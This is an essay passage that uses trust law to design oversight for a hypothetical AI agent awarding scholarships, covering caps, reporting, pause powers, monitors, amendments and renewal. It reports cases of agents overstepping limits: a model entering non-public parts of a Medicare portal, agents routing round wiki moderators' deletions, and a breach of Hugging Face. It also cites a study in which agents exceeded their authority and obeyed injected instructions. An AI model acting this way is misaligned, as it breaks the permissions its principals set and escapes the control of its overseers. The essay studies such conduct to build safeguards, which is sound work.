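The founder can start by listing what the agent may do. It may read applications, write to applicants and the college, and make up to twenty payments a year, each of $1,000 to a student whose enrollment the college has confirmed. It may not invest the money, lend it or hire anyone. Trust law's older method of limiting powers suits this agent better than it suited the manager of S's portfolio, because the agent's job needs few powers. The annual cap means the agent can waste at most $20,000 a year of the $400,000 it could otherwise lose in an afternoon.

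The charity's bank should enforce the cap, because an agent may not respect a limit that exists only in its instructions. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, and expected it to use published statistics. The model instead found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved internal files, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that nobody had authorized this access.

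A list of permitted actions is not enough for the agent to decide which twenty of sixty applicants to choose. The founder needs a general standard for that decision, such as a duty to serve the purposes she described, treat similar applicants alike and disclose any doubts. Erickson recommends a fiduciary standard for conversational AI partly because existing safeguards tend to apply impersonal rules, whereas a fiduciary would consider the user's health and well-being as a whole. The scholarship agent would owe its duty to a purpose instead of a user, but it also needs to use judgment.

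Some parts of such a standard are easy to check. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turned five duties from agency law into events that a program can detect in an agent's log. AI agents negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client, who set a limit and reserved some decisions for her approval. An agent breached its duty of loyalty if it accepted terms worse than her limit, and exceeded its authority if it shared a protected document without asking. Across 17 openly available models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty. Models that closed more deals also tended to respect the duties more often, but a completed deal was a poor indicator of whether the agent had behaved properly in that negotiation. Similarly, a scholarship report that gives only the number of awards would reveal little about whether they were made properly.

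The 48% figure may not apply to the best commercial agents. Liu tested only open-weight models, with extended reasoning switched off or set low, and programmed the other side to exploit every weakness an agent revealed. The method also works best for questions with definite answers. A log can prove that the agent paid somebody who was not enrolled, but not that it overlooked the applicant who most needed help.

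In 2034 the founder's two controls conflict. Under the list, the agent can pay only students on a certificate that no longer exists, but under the standard it should help adults who might have to give up their studies. If the standard prevails, the agent can redefine its own job whenever it finds a good enough reason, but if the list prevails, the money goes unspent. It would be better for the agent to stop and ask. In Liu's tests, asking took one turn and could make an otherwise unauthorized step legitimate. However, the simulated client always answered, while the scholarship agent needs someone other than the founder to ask after 2029.

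### Accounts that somebody reads

Suppose the founder names her nephew to receive the accounts. He has no claim on the money, so she arranges for the charity to pay him a small fee for each report he reads. Each report lists the number of applicants, their ages and courses, and any instruction the agent could not apply. Its payment data comes from the bank's records and its enrollment data from the college's, because the agent's own summary could repeat its mistakes. The nephew also gets five applications with the agent's decisions removed. He decides them himself and compares his answers with the agent's.

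How often should he get a report? Let *r* be the amount the agent pays out each year, *λ* the average number of serious errors that begin each year, *k* the cost of preparing and reading a report, and *t* the number of years between reports. Suppose that an error misdirects every award until the next report reveals it. Since errors begin on average halfway between two reports, the expected cost per year is

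*λrt*/2 + *k*/*t*.

If *r* is $20,000, there is one error every five years and each report costs $100, the total cost is $2,100 a year with annual reports, $900 with quarterly reports and about $1,370 with monthly reports. The total is lowest when *t* is √(2*k*/*λr*), which here is a little under three months.

This assumes he reads each report as soon as it arrives. If he waits three months to read each one, every error lasts three months longer and the expected cost of quarterly reports rises from $900 to $1,900.

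The Medicare incident involved several delays of this kind. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later. The company waited at least another 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach.

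OpenAI was still present as principal and had its own records and a security team, yet it found the breach only in a review of past activity that it began after another incident in July. Australian government systems missed the intrusion too, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

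The first notice was also unreliable. OpenAI said in its September 10 email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Early notices will often contain mistakes, which is a reason to require a prompt first report and a later correction rather than wait for certainty. The nephew should likewise hear within a day or two if the agent pays the wrong person, even if the explanation comes later.

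A legal duty to report may not make reports prompt. Services Australia, the agency that received OpenAI's late warning, already had to notify the national privacy regulator of serious data breaches. The federal auditor found that it had sent 117 of its 165 notices 50 or more days after it became aware of the incident, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The duty probably needs a short deadline, a named recipient and some consequence for missing the deadline.

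Australian officials have recommended part of this for AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that a government review asked ministers to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and to explore protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a reporting law, and had acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify. In an earlier statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behavior.

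Protecting a company that discloses resembles the rule that gives a beneficiary less time to sue once the trustee has fully reported a transaction. Both give someone who might prefer to stay silent a reason to speak. As with a trustee, the protection should depend on how complete the report is, because otherwise a company could gain immunity by sending a vague email.

### Complaints and the power to stop

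A rejected applicant may know that the agent misread her income. The founder can let every applicant ask a member of the charity's board to review a rejection, and require the agent to explain in each rejection letter how to request this. If ten people a year ask and each request takes half an hour, the reviews take five hours of volunteer time a year.

Applicants will not complain about mistakes that benefit them. If the agent mistakenly starts paying school-leavers on the new diploma, both they and the college will be pleased. The nephew should have his own right to object, because someone who gains nothing from the awards needs to defend the founder's purpose.

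Somebody must also be responsible for using these rights. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare incident because nobody had formally reported a crime. By then the incident was public and the prime minister had complained to OpenAI's chief executive. Perhaps officials doubted there was a crime to report, since it was unclear whether the agent had broken Australian law. But the episode also shows how a complaint can go unmade when many people could make it but nobody is responsible for doing so.

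The right to complain is not enough if only someone else can stop the agent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers who studied the episode inferred that OpenAI employees had probably noticed it and shut the agents down. If so, the moderators had to rely on the company to end the harm to their wiki.

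The founder should therefore give the nephew and each board member the power to pause the fund without the others' agreement, by telling the bank to refuse the agent's payments. Two of them should have to agree to restart it, because an unnecessary pause does little harm. If the agent normally pays out evenly through the year, a month's pause delays about $1,700 of awards, while an error that runs all year can waste $20,000. During a pause, the charity should still pay any student who has already enrolled because she was promised an award, since she may have no other way to cover her fees.

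### Who appoints the monitor

The nephew can check the awards, but examining the model that makes them would take specialists with access to the company that developed it. The specialists' usefulness depends on who appoints them, whom they report to and who can act on what they find.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then brought in two researchers from the nonprofit METR and one from the research organization Redwood Research to review the breach. Fortune reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review. It covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The reviewers may have been candid about what they saw, but OpenAI decided what they could examine. A trustee who invited an accountant to examine only one week of her records would similarly limit what the accountant could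 find.

A government can appoint the monitor instead, though it may also have something to hide. Bot Mutiny reports that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and several other bodies ran Australia's review of the Medicare incident. One of those bodies, Services Australia, had failed to notice the intrusion. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how the reviewers judged the agency's performance.

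In October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The government would choose the monitors and receive their reports, which removes the main weakness of reviewers whom the company selects. But an expert who works in a company's offices every day still depends on its staff for explanations and access, and may grow reluctant to annoy them. Trust law suggests that the expert should be able to report without the company's permission, and that someone other than the company should decide whether to keep the expert on.

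The Australian government has since announced a regulator that would evaluate models independently and impose financial penalties. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government had not yet specified the penalties. Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027. A regulator with the power to fine companies could act on a monitor's findings, which a monitor alone cannot do. But the AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Bot Mutiny quotes from the Guardian, doubts that a government can fine such wealthy companies enough, and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. The review asked officials to consider an offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

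A law could also require every developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. If the developer could choose and dismiss the auditor, the auditor would have the same reason to be lenient as a monitoring firm whose contract depends on the charity it watches. The regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditor and receiving the report directly. Annual audits are also slow, and auditors who visited each January would have reached the Medicare breach about seven months after it happened, later than OpenAI's own review, which was itself late. Audits can show whether a company's system for detecting incidents works, but they cannot replace prompt incident reports.

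None of these monitors would help much with the scholarship fund in 2034. An expert at the developer's office might discover that the model hides its reasoning, but would have no reason to know that a college had closed its bookkeeping course. The agent could follow its instructions and still defeat the founder's purpose. Unless a monitoring firm of the kind Manne proposed takes on such small funds, this one depends on the nephew to monitor the agent.

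### Changing the instructions

When the certificate disappears, the agent should report that it can no longer make awards and suggest alternatives, such as the new diploma, a bookkeeping course at another college, or evening courses in other subjects. It should not choose among them. If it could, it could solve any difficulty by giving itself an easier task, such as paying the first twenty people who apply.

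The nephew and one board member with no connection to the college could make the decision together. They would ask what the founder would probably have wanted, as an American court does when it departs from a dead settlor's terms. If she had left a letter explaining that she took the certificate at forty-one, after a divorce, while working days in a shop, it would suggest that she cared more about adults with jobs than about bookkeeping. Evening courses in other subjects would then be closer to her wishes than a full-time accounting diploma. Without the letter, they would probably favour the diploma because of the word "bookkeeping". Writing the letter in 2026 might take the founder an hour, and it could help them more than any rule about amendment.

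The agent must also be able to tell a genuine amendment from a false one. An applicant could write in her form that the board has extended the scheme to all students. Liu tested a similar trick, in which the other side hid an instruction to the agent in its message. The agents obeyed 5% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Amendments should therefore reach the agent by a route that applicants and the college cannot use, and the bank should keep following the old payment rules until both amenders confirm the change.

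An agent can also fail to apply a genuine change. In 30% of Liu's situations, the client tightened her limit partway through the negotiation, and an agreement that met the old limit but not the new one counted as a breach. If the amenders exclude the full-time diploma in March, they should check a few awards in April to make sure the agent has stopped using the old rule.

Who can change the instructions matters long before anyone needs to. Suppose the college could amend them alone, and that each year there is a 5% chance that it diverts the fund for good to something the founder would have opposed, such as discounts to attract full-time students. The probability that this happens within the fund's first eight years is

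1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

The fund would have a one-in-three chance of losing its purpose before the certificate closed. If two independent people had to agree, and the annual chance fell to 1%, the risk over eight years would be about 8%.

A founder who feared diversion might forbid any amendment. The agent would then follow her words exactly, but from 2034 the remaining $240,000 would be useless to the people she wanted to help. The money might also go to the wrong people. If applicants discovered that the agent still looked for the word "bookkeeping", some would describe the new diploma that way and receive awards, while an honest shop assistant taking an evening payroll course would get nothing.

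The founder could reduce both dangers by making the requirements for amendment depend on what has gone wrong. She could let the two amenders act fairly easily when the agent has been unable to make awards for six months, because the old terms are then achieving nothing. A change that somebody merely prefers should need a longer notice period and stronger evidence of her wishes. Six months without awards would delay $10,000 of help, but that seems acceptable if it makes the fund harder to divert while it still works. The test will not catch every failure, since an agent that misinterprets an outdated rule may keep paying people, and the nephew would have to notice that in the accounts.

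### Replacing the agent without proof of fault

The charity's board may want to replace the model simply because a better one is available. Courts protected a trustee from removal partly because the settlor had picked her, but the founder probably had no comparable reason to trust one particular model. The board should therefore not have to prove misconduct to replace it.

The board should have to show that the replacement model is better. Suppose it gives the new model the same instructions and last year's sixty applications, and the two models disagree about eight of them. The nephew and a board member can read those eight in an evening. If they prefer the new model's choice in six cases, they have some reason to switch, though eight disagreements are too few to settle the matter. They should also read some applications on which the models agree, in case both make the same mistake.

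Liu's results suggest that this test is worth running. Models reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 6% to 75% of negotiations, depending on the model. Larger models within a family tended to do better, but the trend was not statistically significant for any family, so a board should not assume that a bigger model will be more faithful. Liu tried better prompting and a guard written in code on only one model, and neither raised its rate substantially. If that holds for other models, a board with an unreliable agent may gain more by replacing it than by adding instructions.

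Because the agent is easy to replace, the board could also try five models and keep the one that gives the most money to the college's favorite students, a danger similar to one that arises when trustees can be removed. To prevent this, the nephew could choose the test applications and judge the models' decisions without knowing which model made each one. The board would also have to keep the founder's letter and the record of past decisions. Her answers to the old agent's questions from 2026 to 2029 are the best evidence of what she meant by students who might have to give up, and without them the new model would have to guess.

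A better model would not solve the problem of 2034. If the instructions are to fund a course that no longer exists, a more obedient agent may follow them more strictly and so make no awards. The board needs to decide whether the agent or its instructions are at fault before it pays for a replacement.

### An expiry date unless somebody renews

All these controls rely on people who may lose interest, move away or die. The rule against perpetuities once set an outer limit on arrangements whose future nobody could clearly foresee, and an expiry date could similarly limit an agent's authority, over a much shorter period. For example, the agent's authority to make payments could end after three years unless a named person renews it. The bank would enforce the date, because an agent that misinterprets its instructions might also misinterpret its expiry date.

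The first term would end in June 2029. If the founder had died that March and nobody else at the charity was paying attention, somebody would have to notice when the term lapsed. Without an expiry date, the agent could run unsupervised until 2046 and pay out another $340,000. With three-year terms, if the last person watching stops at a random moment, the agent will run unwatched for about eighteen months on average and pay out $30,000. Quarterly accounts should reveal most problems sooner, so the expiry date matters mainly when nobody is reading them.

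Renewal should require more than a click. The nephew might have to read a three-year summary, decide a few sample applications and phone the college to confirm that the course is still running. That ten-minute call would have revealed the closure at the 2035 renewal even if every other control had failed. No AI agent, including the one being renewed, should be able to carry out the renewal, because its purpose is to find out whether a person is still willing to take responsibility.

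A day's work every three years is a small burden for one small fund, but a larger one for an organization with hundreds of agents. Organizations are adopting agents quickly. Raji and Bashir cite KPMG figures in which the share deploying them rose from 11% to 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025. A company with 500 agents and three-year terms would have to renew about 167 a year. It could reasonably give longer terms to agents that only read documents, and shorter ones to agents that spend money or make decisions about people. If its managers don't have time to review even the agents on shorter terms, they probably have more agents than they can supervise.

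A missed deadline can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. A student who received half her award in May should not lose the rest because the nephew was on holiday in June. The bank could warn him and the board three months before the deadline, and the charity could pay any award it had already promised. After that, the agent should stop accepting applications.

Someone with the power to renew can use it to force an amendment. If the college held this power, it could refuse to renew until the board admitted its full-time students, a change the amendment rules were meant to prevent. The person who renews should therefore have to accept or reject the terms as they stand, and should not gain from refusing. The founder could direct any unspent money to an established charity for adult students that has no say in the renewal. If nobody will spend one day every three years on the fund, that charity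 is likely to use the money better than an unsupervised agent.
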